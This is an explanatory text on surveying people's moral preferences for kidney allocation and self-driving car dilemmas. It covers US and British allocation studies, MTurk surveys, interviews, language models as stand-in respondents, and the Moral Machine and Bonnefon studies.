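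Larkin warns that the overall ratings lean towards the views of hospital professionals and that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. She also reports ratings that weight all six groups equally. This reduces the hospital professionals' influence but gives too much to the few members of the public who took part. As a group, these roughly four people get a sixth of the total weight, the same as the group of about 280 hospital professionals, so one member of the public counts as much as roughly 70 professionals.

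The groups disagreed in ways that partly match their interests. At an April 2022 meeting of the kidney committee, the chair said that patients and the public put more weight than others on past living donors and less on medical urgency (OPTN, 2022). Another member suggested that patients might be worrying about their own donors, who could need a kidney later. The vice chair wondered whether some people had misunderstood medical urgency. Members also noticed that the public cared more about waiting time, and that procurement staff, who have to get the organs delivered, cared more about nearby patients.

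The network's accounts differ on how much this matters. Larkin stresses the variability between groups. Four months later, *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) describes the same results as generally consistent. Both can be true if the groups mostly agreed on the order of the aims but disagreed about how much more important one aim was than another. But a scoring formula depends on the aims' relative importance as well as their order.

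### From the community's ranking to draft weights

Larkin and White say the committee used the AHP weights as a guide, and that these were "not being rigidly used to prescribe weights". The committee asked for simulations of five policies. One reproduced the existing rules, and another stayed close to the combined results from the community and the committee. A third raised the weight on transplant outcomes from 10% to 40%, which cut every other weight by a third. A fourth raised the weight on proximity from 10% to 30%, and a fifth gave proximity extra weight only for kidneys that are hard to place.

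The committee then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025), which Larkin co-wrote, says that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. An earlier paper, *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describes a different approach that combines machine learning, simulation and optimisation to map the efficient frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on another.

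The committee could now name the results it wanted and have the computer look for weights that produced them, instead of choosing weights and seeing what happened. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists the goals, which include fewer deaths on the waiting list, fewer early transplant failures and smaller differences in transplant rates by race, sex, blood type and location. The policies also had to provide at least as many transplants as the current rules for children and for the patients who are hardest to match.

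The resulting weights differ greatly from the community's ranking. In all four draft policies, the patients who are hardest to match because of their antibodies can receive 0.400 of a point, while medical urgency is worth 0.096. With everything else equal, a patient who is almost impossible to match would rank above a medically urgent one, the reverse of what participants preferred. This happens because the network told participants to ignore how often each situation arises, but the computer's calculation has to include how rarely these patients get a suitable kidney.

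Waiting time also counts for little. In Policy A2, ten years of waiting earn 0.039, so the 0.096 for medical urgency is worth about 25 years. A patient next door to the donor hospital would rank above one 1,000 nautical miles away who had waited ten years longer, although participants preferred the one who had waited longer. *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* objects that the models undervalue time on dialysis, because a full match on the HLA-DR markers earns one point and a year of waiting only 0.1. Those figures appear to be unweighted ratings. With the weights in Temple's four drafts, a full match is worth between 2.4 and 5.9 years of waiting rather than ten. The objection still has force, because a full match is worth only two years under the current points.

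The people who set the goals and constraints therefore had more influence over the drafts than the 431 participants did. In September 2023 the network's board added further aims, such as wasting fewer kidneys and offering fewer out of order. The committee was still revising its models in January 2025, and HRSA says the next step is to study how the draft policies would affect the number of unused kidneys. Work on lung allocation has moved faster, and *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that a continuous score for lung patients was approved for clinical use in March 2023.

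### Patients, professionals and ethnic minorities in Britain

Clark and colleagues measured group differences more precisely, using pairwise comparisons in a discrete choice experiment. The respondents were 908 kidney patients, 113 healthcare professionals, 48 living donors or relatives of deceased donors, and 41 carers. Each questionnaire had nine pairs of possible recipients, who differed in waiting time, tissue match, age, number of dependants and other illnesses.

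The researchers converted each feature's weight into years of waiting. For patients, the fitted weight was 0.0635 for one extra dependant and 0.0443 for one year of waiting, so one extra dependant counted for as much as 1.43 more years on the list (0.0635 / 0.0443). The table gives these values with their 95% confidence intervals. The illnesses in the table are ones the recipient has in addition to kidney disease.

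| Reason for priority | Patients, in years of waiting | Professionals, in years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One year younger | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.19) | 0.48 (0.31 to 0.66) |
| One more dependant | 1.43 (1.17 to 1.69) | 1.56 (0.72 to 2.41) |
| No life-shortening illness rather than a moderate one | −0.01 (−1.03 to 1.01) | 4.50 (1.09 to 7.91) |
| A moderate life-shortening illness rather than a severe one | 15.32 (13.45 to 17.20) | 19.42 (12.71 to 26.14) |
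| A moderate illness affecting quality of life rather than a severe one | 4.18 (3.12 to 5.23) | 9.01 (5.44 to 12.59) |

The professionals gave age about three times as much weight as the patients did. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 65-year-old need the same kidney, and the 65-year-old has waited ten years longer. The patients treated a 45-year age gap as equal to about 7 years of waiting, so under their weighting the 65-year-old gets the kidney. The professionals treated it as equal to about 22 years, so under theirs the kidney goes to the 20-year-old.

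Some of the other reported differences are less convincing. The paper reports that professionals cared significantly less than patients about tissue matching, with a value of 1.27 years against 1.41 for each percentage point of kidney survival. But the professionals' interval runs from 0.24 to 2.31, which includes the patients' figure. The results for carers and donors are even less certain because so few took part.

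Ethnic minority patients differed from the white majority mainly on tissue matching. Majority patients valued each extra percentage point of survival at 1.54 years of waiting, while minority patients valued it at 0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest this is because minorities donate fewer organs, so a rule that rewards close matches puts minority patients at a disadvantage. The patients whom such a rule would disadvantage therefore also held the minority opinion about matching.

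An earlier paper from the same project, by Clark, Gumber and Leech (2009), reported that minority patients would not give priority to younger recipients either. The 2012 analysis does not support this, since it found that a year of age was worth 0.15 years of waiting to minority patients and 0.16 to the majority. The minority sample was also small, with 96 people, and seems to have included 27 white respondents from backgrounds such as Irish.

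Non-white patients made up 7.7% of those who gave their ethnicity, compared with about 20% of British kidney patients. A representative sample would have been better, but it would not have changed the average much. If non-white patients had made up a fifth of the sample, the average value of a percentage point of survival would have fallen only from about 1.4 to about 1.3 years of waiting. Including people in a survey means their judgements count, but averaging can still leave them with very little influence.

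### Weighting by stake or expertise

One response is to count some people's answers more heavily. Whoever runs the survey has to choose weights for the groups, because even a plain headcount gives the most influence to whichever group is easiest to recruit. In the British study, a year of age is worth about 0.20 years of waiting on average if every patient and professional counts equally, and 0.32 if the two groups count equally. The 45-year age gap between the 20-year-old and the 65-year-old is then worth about 9 years of waiting under a headcount and 14 with equal group weights. The older patient has waited ten years longer, so he gets the kidney under a headcount but not when the groups have equal weight.

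One reason to weight people by stake is that a mistake in the rule harms a patient far more than a passer-by. This weighting works best when the answers are treated as votes, since people with more to lose arguably deserve more say. But it gives more influence to the people whose moral judgements are hardest to separate from their interests. The British patients, for instance, preferred recipients with a moderate illness affecting quality of life, such as mild asthma, to recipients with no such illness. The researchers suggest this is because many patients have such illnesses themselves.

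Having a stake in the outcome doesn't always bias someone's judgement, though. Minority patients who reject tissue matching may be acting in their own interest, or they may have noticed an unfairness that majority patients had no reason to think about. A survey that discounts answers from people with a stake would lose that information. It seems better to balance the groups so that no single interest dominates than to look for people who have no interest at all.

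Weighting by expertise fits the view that people's answers are evidence of what is right, but it requires knowing who has good moral judgement. Some researchers ask only experts anyway. *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria* used a version of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in which experts narrowed 11 factors to eight and then weighted them. Their technical knowledge does not settle how to weigh age against waiting time, a question on which British patients and professionals differed.

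Experts can also influence the result by choosing the questions. In the pilot for the British study, respondents gave a high ranking to whether a patient's illness was self-inflicted. The researchers dropped this feature after medical professionals advised that alcohol or drug misuse rarely leads to a kidney transplant. They also dropped employment status, because most pilot respondents objected to it. Both decisions may have been right, but in the first the professionals overruled the respondents.

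### Language models as substitute respondents

Surveys are slow, and some groups are hard to reach. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and researchers have used them to simulate survey respondents. For kidney allocation, the evidence so far suggests that the models are poor substitutes for human respondents.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers from earlier kidney studies with those of nine models released in 2024 and 2025. In one experiment, the models chose between two patients in 14 scenarios that varied age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model answered the full set 60 times, giving 840 answers per model.

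About 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority's choice in the scenario. Among the models, the share of answers that differed from a model's own usual choice ranged from 0.24% (two answers out of 840) to 6.19%. Running one model many times therefore does not reproduce the disagreement among many people, and a minority opinion could disappear from the data almost entirely.

The models also weighted the features differently from people. In a second experiment, 289 people had compared eight kinds of patient who differed in age, drinking and health. They generally put age before drinking, while many of the models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who rarely drank. Nearly all the models made the same choices as people when one patient was better on every feature,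 but their choices differed on the difficult trade-offs, where a survey is most needed.

Many people flipped a coin between the patients when they had that option, but the models hardly ever did. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a follow-up study, found the reverse. It tested 12 newer models in 19 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. When one patient had harmed his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs and the other had not, about 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the one who had not. Models did so 9.4% of the time with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it, because most models chose at random.

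The difference probably comes from the scenarios. In the follow-up, the patients were otherwise identical and their habits did not affect how well the transplant would work, so blame was the only basis for choosing between them. The models rated it unfair to decide on that basis, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people averaged 3.9. A researcher who had only checked whether the models held the patient responsible for his habit would have thought them excellent stand-ins for people, because the average ratings on that question were almost identical, at 4.43 out of 5 for models and 4.42 for people.

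The better moral argument may support the models' answers here, since many ethicists reject blame as a basis for allocating organs. That would be a reason to consider the argument, as a committee might consider a philosopher's, but not to count the models' answers as the public's. If survey answers count as votes, even a model that predicted them perfectly could not replace the survey, because the people affected would not have voted.

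Training a model on human answers helps, but someone has to collect the answers first. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that learns yes-or-no rules, reached 78% using the same data. The trained models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had wanted to flip a coin.

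## Surveying people about who should get a kidney

The scores that broke ties in the kidney exchange simulations came from two surveys that Freedman and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. They asked 100 people which features of a patient should matter, then asked 289 others to choose between patients who differed in three of those features.

### The features people named

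The first survey was open-ended because the researchers wanted the features to come from respondents. Freedman (2017), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, an undergraduate thesis on the same data, gives the full wording. Respondents read that a country was setting up a waiting list for patients who needed a kidney from a stranger. They then answered the question "What factors do you think the policy morally ought to take into account?" by typing at least four factors and a reason for each, and did the same for factors that the policy "morally ought NOT to take into account".

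Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They discarded anything that American allocation already considered, such as whether donor and patient are compatible, and kept the categories that more people wanted in than out:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
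| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Life expectancy and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude, such as mental readiness for surgery | 6 | 0 |

Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer report in *AI Methods in Bioethics* (2020) that most people rejected religion as well as race. Only the top three categories went into the second survey. Freedman and colleagues say they chose this cut-off because mentions fell sharply, from 44 for general health to 18 for dependants. The Outline gives a different reason for why they left dependants out.

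These numbers reflect what people thought to mention, which may differ from what they would accept if asked. Both pages of the survey used age as their example, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably led more people to mention it. They also think many more people might have supported counting a criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly. Of the 13 mentions of a criminal record, nine supported counting it. The thesis reports this as 69% of respondents, although there were 100 respondents.

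### Choosing between eight patients

For the second survey, the researchers gave each feature two possible values:

| Feature | Expected to be preferred | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "30 years old" | "70 years old" |
| Drinking | "1 alcoholic drink per month (prior to diagnosis)" | "5 alcoholic drinks per day (prior to diagnosis)" |
| Other health | "no other major health problems" | "skin cancer in remission" |

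Freedman set the younger patients' age at 30 instead of 20 so that the heavy drinkers among them would not also be breaking the law. The drinking had to come before the diagnosis because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the list.

Three features with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Every respondent judged all 28 pairs in random order. They imagined that a kidney had just become available and that it was their job to choose who got it, and they had to pick one patient from each pair. The two patients had joined the list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were both compatible with the kidney.

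In 19 of the pairs, one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every feature, and between 89% and 97% of people chose that patient. The other nine pairs involved a trade-off. The table shows how many of the 289 people chose each patient, based on the counts in Freedman's thesis. "Healthy" means having no other major health problems.

| More popular patient | Less popular patient | Votes | Share for the first |
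|---|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 264 to 25 | 91% |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 230 to 59 | 80% |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 222 to 67 | 77% |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 201 to 88 | 70% |
| 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 199 to 90 | 69% |
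| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 197 to 92 | 68% |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 183 to 106 | 63% |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 180 to 109 | 62% |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 151 to 138 | 52% |

Most respondents put age ahead of drinking, and drinking ahead of cancer. They agreed more about whether drinking should count than about how much it should count. When two patients differed only in drinking, 93% to 97% chose the one who drank rarely, slightly more than chose the favored patient when only age (92% to 95%) or cancer (89% to 91%) differed. But when the younger patient drank more, over a third of respondents chose the 70-year-old.

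The last pair in the table split almost evenly, and a margin of 13 votes could easily be chance. The pair also shows that a ranking can depend on how researchers add up the answers. When the two patients were compared directly, slightly more people chose the 30-year-old than the 70-year-old. But across all the comparisons each patient appeared in, the 70-year-old won 56% of the time and the 30-year-old 43.5%, so a ranking by total wins puts the older patient first.

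Respondents took seven minutes on average to complete the survey, which leaves at most 15 seconds per pair. The fastest took a minute and a half, or about three seconds per pair. That is probably long enough to see that one patient is better on every feature, but not much time to weigh a 40-year age difference against a history of heavy drinking.

### Whether responsibility for illness should count

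These answers don't show whether people blamed heavy drinkers or expected their transplants to fail. In *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of blame. They analysed answers from 445 online workers, after excluding 75 others who failed attention checks. Each respondent considered two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient B had a history of heavy drinking, drug abuse or smoking, and patient A had never had that habit. B had since stopped, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as A. Respondents could give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random.

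The researchers also varied what the patients had known about the risk to their kidneys. These are the results for drinking:

| What the patients knew about the risk | Kidney to A | Kidney to B | Random | Agreement that B was at fault for missing out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They knew | 70% | 7% | 24% | 5.22 |
| They didn't know but could easily have found out | 68% | 4% | 28% | 4.74 |
| They didn't know and couldn't easily have found out | 62% | 1% | 37% | 4.56 |

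People thought B was less at fault if he had not known the risk, whether or not he could have found out. But they were noticeably more willing to give him an equal chance only if he could not easily have found out. Judging fault is therefore different from choosing a recipient, and researchers who asked only about fault could easily mispredict who would get the kidney.

Averaged over the three habits and three levels of knowledge, 67.6% of people chose A. The language-model comparison by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce described earlier has the same figure for humans and appears to use the same answers, so the two studies should not count as separate evidence about public opinion.

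The preference for the non-drinker is much weaker here than in the earlier survey, where 96% chose the light drinker when both patients were 30 and otherwise healthy. The random option accounts for some of the difference. If everyone who chose it in the first row had instead split evenly between the two patients, A's share would have risen to about 82%. The rest of the gap suggests that some of Freedman's respondents were thinking about prognosis, though the wording and the samples also differed.

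In a smaller experiment with 188 people, Chan and colleagues asked whether a patient was responsible for not being selected for a transplant. 
Of the participants, 75% said yes for a heavy drinker who kept drinking after the diagnosis, compared with 52% for one who stopped. Many people seem to care about what a patient does once he knows he is ill, as well as how he became ill.

Chan and colleagues note that ethical theories differ on whether responsibility should count. An act consequentialist, who judges each choice by its future effects, would consider past drinking only as evidence of how well a transplant would work. A rule consequentialist, who asks which rules would do the most good if widely known, could penalise it to discourage unhealthy habits. That deterrent is probably weak, since people undeterred by the risk of kidney failure are unlikely to be deterred by a lower place in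 the queue.

Critics object that denying someone a kidney for past conduct punishes him without a trial. Chan and colleagues reply that a doctor choosing between two patients is helping one of them and need not condemn the other, who may get a kidney later. This is reasonable for a single choice, but on a waiting list a fixed penalty would hold the same patient back every time a kidney became available, and he might die before his turn. Chan and colleagues also admit that doctors would struggle to tell who was responsible. They suggest presuming responsibility and letting patients argue for exceptions, but this would place the burden of proof on seriously ill patients.

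### People who reason in different ways

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 20 Americans, conducted between January and July 2024 to find out how people reach these decisions. The interviewees imagined they had joined a hospital committee writing new allocation rules. They discussed which features should count, then thought aloud while choosing between two patients in each of three comparisons.

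The first comparison set two features that the interviewee cared about against each other. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and described patients by six features: expected years of life gained from the transplant, number of dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees chose the same patient in one of these comparisons, and 12 did in the other.

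Almost all the interviewees ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being asked. Twelve gave reasons for counting dependants, a much larger proportion than the 18 in 100 who had named them in the open-ended survey. Interviewers asked about dependants if the interviewee had not mentioned them, so the difference supports the earlier worry that open-ended lists miss features people would accept. Among those who wanted to count drinking or smoking, some doubted that the patient would look after the new kidney, while others held his past conduct against him.

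The interviewees also combined features in different ways. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before counting it. One considered whether a patient had any dependants, but not whether there was one child or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted waiting time only within a range of roughly five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that people survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average, so the thresholds might well have been different with another briefing.

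Some people considered features in order of importance. One looked first at years of life gained and turned to dependants "only if the first factor is close". Others weighed features differently depending on the case. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, and two thought dependent children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A few gave each patient points, the method most like a scoring formula.

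Two people can use different methods to choose between two patients and still agree most of the time. Suppose Ruth chooses the patient who would gain more years of life if the gap is at least five years. If the gap is smaller, she chooses the one with more dependants, and if they have the same number, the one who has waited longer. Daniel chooses the patient with more points, giving one for each year of life gained, three for each dependant and one for each year of waiting.

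| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants | Years waited | Daniel's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| X | 12 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Z | 8 | 1 | 4 | 15 |

These four patients form six pairs, and Ruth and Daniel agree on five. Both choose W over Y and Z, X over Y and Z, and Z over Y. They disagree about W and X. Ruth considers only the eight extra years of life, so she chooses W. Daniel also counts X's two dependants and longer wait, so he chooses X by 24 points to 22.

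A researcher who saw only Ruth's six choices could easily conclude that she uses points too, with more weight on years of life. Weights of 2 for each year gained, 4 for each dependant and 1 for each year waited reproduce all six choices. But suppose a fifth patient would gain 15 years, has four dependants and has waited ten years. The fitted formula gives this patient 56 points and W 42, so it predicts that Ruth will choose the fifth patient. She would still choose W, who would gain five more years.

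Ruth's preferences can even be circular. For example, three patients might have waited equally long, where the first would gain 18 years of life and has no dependants, the second would gain 14 and has one, and the third would gain 10 and has two. Ruth prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because a gap of four years is too small to decide. But she prefers the first to the third, because that gap is eight years. No scoring formula can reproduce these choices, since a formula always puts patients in a consistent order. That isn't necessarily a fault in the formula, because Ruth's rule doesn't determine who should get the kidney if all three patients need the same one.

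Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need more flexible models, fitted to each person separately. Their 20 interviews show that people describe their reasoning in these different ways, but are too few to show how common each way is. The sample leaned liberal on social issues and included nobody over 53, which is a serious gap because age is one of the main features in dispute.

People may also describe their reasoning differently from how they actually decide. Most interviewees said weighing features described their approach best, but they could not give exact weights. Four changed their minds during the interview, including one who was swayed by working hours "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six were uncertain about their decisions. Most thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 of the 20 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

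### How closely the surveys resemble real allocation

The survey with eight patients could not have detected most of these differences, because each feature had only two values. Someone who considers age first, then drinking, then cancer gives the same 28 answers as someone who adds up weights of 4 for age, 2 for drinking and 1 for cancer. To tell the two apart, researchers would need patients closer in age. Someone who strictly puts age first would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 31-year-old who rarely drinks, but someone who adds up weights could decide that one year matters less than the drinking.

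Real patients also have ages between 30 and 70. Suppose being 30 instead of 70 is worth 3 points. If priority falls steadily with age, a 45-year-old gets about half a point more than a 52-year-old. If it falls only at 65, they get the same number of points. Both rules fit the survey answers equally well, but they would rank many real patients differently. Freedman and colleagues accept that a real exchange would need more than two values for age.

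They also think that whoever sets priorities should be able to get expert advice, for example on the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. Their respondents had no such advice, so one respondent might have pictured a minor cancer that had been cured while another pictured a disease likely to return. People with the same moral views could therefore have given different answers.

The setting was different too, because both surveys described a waiting list, whereas the researchers used the answers to break ties in a kidney exchange. Even as evidence about a waiting list, they are limited, because the two patients being compared had always joined at the same time. The answers therefore cannot show how many years of waiting should outweigh a difference in age, which anyone designing a points formula has to decide.

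Freedman and colleagues describe the respondents as very diverse because those in the second survey were aged 19 to 70 and ranged from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, but this range does not make the sample representative. The thesis reports that almost half the participants were aged 26 to 35 and almost three quarters were white. People close in age to the 30-year-old patient may have been more likely to favour him, but readers cannot check this because neither publication breaks down the answers by age.

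Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the priorities. Including a broader group would help address concerns about who took the survey, but respondents would still need more realistic patient descriptions to compare.

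## Surveying people about whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine is a website that surveyed people about dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed. It covered nine features, compared with three in the kidney survey with eight patients, which had 289 respondents. Researchers at MIT launched the website in June 2016 and later translated it into nine more languages. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

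### How the website built its dilemmas

Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The twenty characters were a man and a woman, an elderly man and woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a large man and woman, two athletes, two executives, two doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

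Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested six features, with two dilemmas each for species, age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of lives. To test age, the software might put two boys and a woman on one side and two men and an elderly woman on the other, so that the groups differed only in age. The remaining dilemma was completely random.

The software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These variations raised the number of possible dilemmas from 1.4 million to about 26 million. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later criticised the survey for not letting visitors answer that both groups deserved equal treatment.

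### What respondents preferred

Awad and colleagues measure each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, they subtract the chance that respondents spared the older group from the chance that they spared the younger one, which gives 0.49. Respondents always spared exactly one group, so they must have spared the younger one about 75% of the time. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, which means the car stayed on course in about 53% of their choices.

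The table lists all nine preferences from strongest to weakest, with the differences between countries that Awad and colleagues point out.

| Preference | Differences between countries |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | Stronger in individualistic cultures |
| Young over old | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, much stronger in the Southern |
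| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Similar in all clusters, but stronger in richer countries |
| Higher social status over lower | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, much stronger in the Southern |
| Fit people over large people | Especially strong in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | Especially strong in the Southern cluster |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Similar in all clusters |
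| Staying on course over swerving | None pointed out |

In the random dilemmas, the probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a lone girl than for a lone adult, and 0.16 lower for a cat. The criminal ranked between the dog and the cat. Anyone who wanted to build these answers into a car would need to filter out prejudice of the kind discussed earlier.

The effect of age (0.49) is about eight times that of staying on course (0.06), but this doesn't mean that age mattered eight times as much, because the age tests always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues expect that adding dilemmas between groups of the same type would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, and increase those of staying on course, being a pedestrian and crossing legally.

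The averages also don't show how much people disagreed. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every respondent spared the young in three quarters of dilemmas, or that three quarters of respondents always did so and the rest never did. A minority wants the opposite rule only in the second case.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled each effect to show how far a country was above or below the average. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the countries or groups whose nine effects were most similar, which produced three large clusters.

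The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The scores are relative to the average, so the Eastern cluster's low score for sparing the young means a weaker than average preference for the young, not a preference for the old.

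Countries therefore agree much more on the direction of most preferences than on their strength. In nearly all countries, for instance, respondents preferred to spare women, but the strength of that preference varied. Agreement on direction settles a choice when only one feature differs, but not a choice between one child and two adults, where a preference for the young conflicts with a preference for saving more lives. If people in one country value a child's life at 2.2 adult lives and people in another value it at 1.4, the first would spare the child and the second would spare the adults.

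Some of these differences correlate with measures of culture and wealth. Respondents in collectivist cultures gave less priority to the young. Those in richer countries and in countries with stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. The preference for people of higher status was stronger where incomes were more unequal, and the preference for women was stronger where women's health and survival were better relative to men's.

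Awad and colleagues call the preferences "highly correlated" with such measures, but the correlations they report are only about 0.3 to 0.5. Across 72 countries, the correlation between a country's cultural distance from the United States and its distance in moral preferences was 0.49, which suggests that culture accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation (0.49 squared is 0.24).

The link with inequality matters for how to use the answers. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that followed those preferences would give the poor less protection because their society already treated them worse. Awad and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that egalitarian norms influence both how much inequality a country tolerates and how its people answer.

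### Who took part

The respondents selected themselves. Among the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic details, 27% were women, and most respondents were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want, though they think the sample is close to the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That similarity is more useful for predicting sales than for deciding whom a car should hit, since pedestrians who will never own one have just as much at stake.

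Reweighting can correct part of the imbalance. If women are 27% of a sample and half the population, counting each woman's answer about 2.7 times as much as each man's gives women half the total weight. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents by age, gender, income and education to match census data, and only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. But reweighting is reliable only if, within each group, people who visited the website think like people who didn't.

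Weighting countries is harder, because the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every country counted equally, a respondent in the smallest sample would have about 4,400 times as much influence as one in the largest. Weighting countries by population would give the most influence to countries such as China and India. Awad and colleagues consider each option defensible but open to criticism, and they did not reweight the countries in their main analysis.

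Personal characteristics such as gender, income and religion made little difference to the answers, and none of them reversed a preference. The oldest and youngest quarters of respondents both favoured the young. But the sample was young, so the oldest quarter probably includes many people in their thirties and forties. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of what 70-year-olds think, who are the affected minority if cars spare the young.

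### The citizen and the buyer

Before the Moral Machine went online, three of its creators had found that individual respondents held conflicting views. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports their six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2015. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

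In the third survey, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But when they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

In the fourth, participants divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for the participant's own. A review, *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), describes a study whose respondents would pay extra for a "selfish" car.

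If the same person approves of one car but would buy the other, a rule should arguably follow what they approve of, because that is a moral judgement, while what they would buy mostly reflects self-interest.

Self-interest also gives people a reason to want everyone bound by the rule they approve of. Suppose a crash will kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the 11. Your chance of dying is 10 in 11 if cars protect their passengers and 1 in 11 if they minimise deaths. You would do slightly better if everyone else's car minimised deaths and yours protected you, which is why Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. The argument is weaker for people who drive everywhere.

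People's answers as buyers are still useful for predicting whether they will buy self-driving cars. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year with human drivers, and would have 200 if everyone used self-driving cars that protect their passengers or 195 if everyone used cars that minimise deaths. Suppose also that deaths fall in proportion to the share of people who switch. If 60% would switch to the protective car, 520 people would die each year. A law requiring cars that minimise deaths would save lives only if at least 59.6% still switched. A much smaller fall in demand than the one in the survey would cancel the benefit, because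 so few of the deaths occur in crashes that force a choice between passenger and pedestrians.

Citizens' views are also hard to turn into a rule. In the fifth survey, participants rated self-sacrifice as highly moral, but their average support for requiring it by law stayed below the midpoint of the scale. These views are consistent, since people often admire a sacrifice that they wouldn't force on anyone. But a car's software must be programmed either to make the sacrifice or not. Letting each owner choose would mean following the buyer instead of the citizen, and Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly chose an algorithm would be to blame for the deaths it caused.

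It is probably best to base the rule on people's moral judgements and use their buying intentions to decide whether and how fast to introduce it. Those intentions date from 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues did not expect them to be permanent. Buying intentions also matter less for driverless taxis, since a company owns the car and the passenger buys only a ride.

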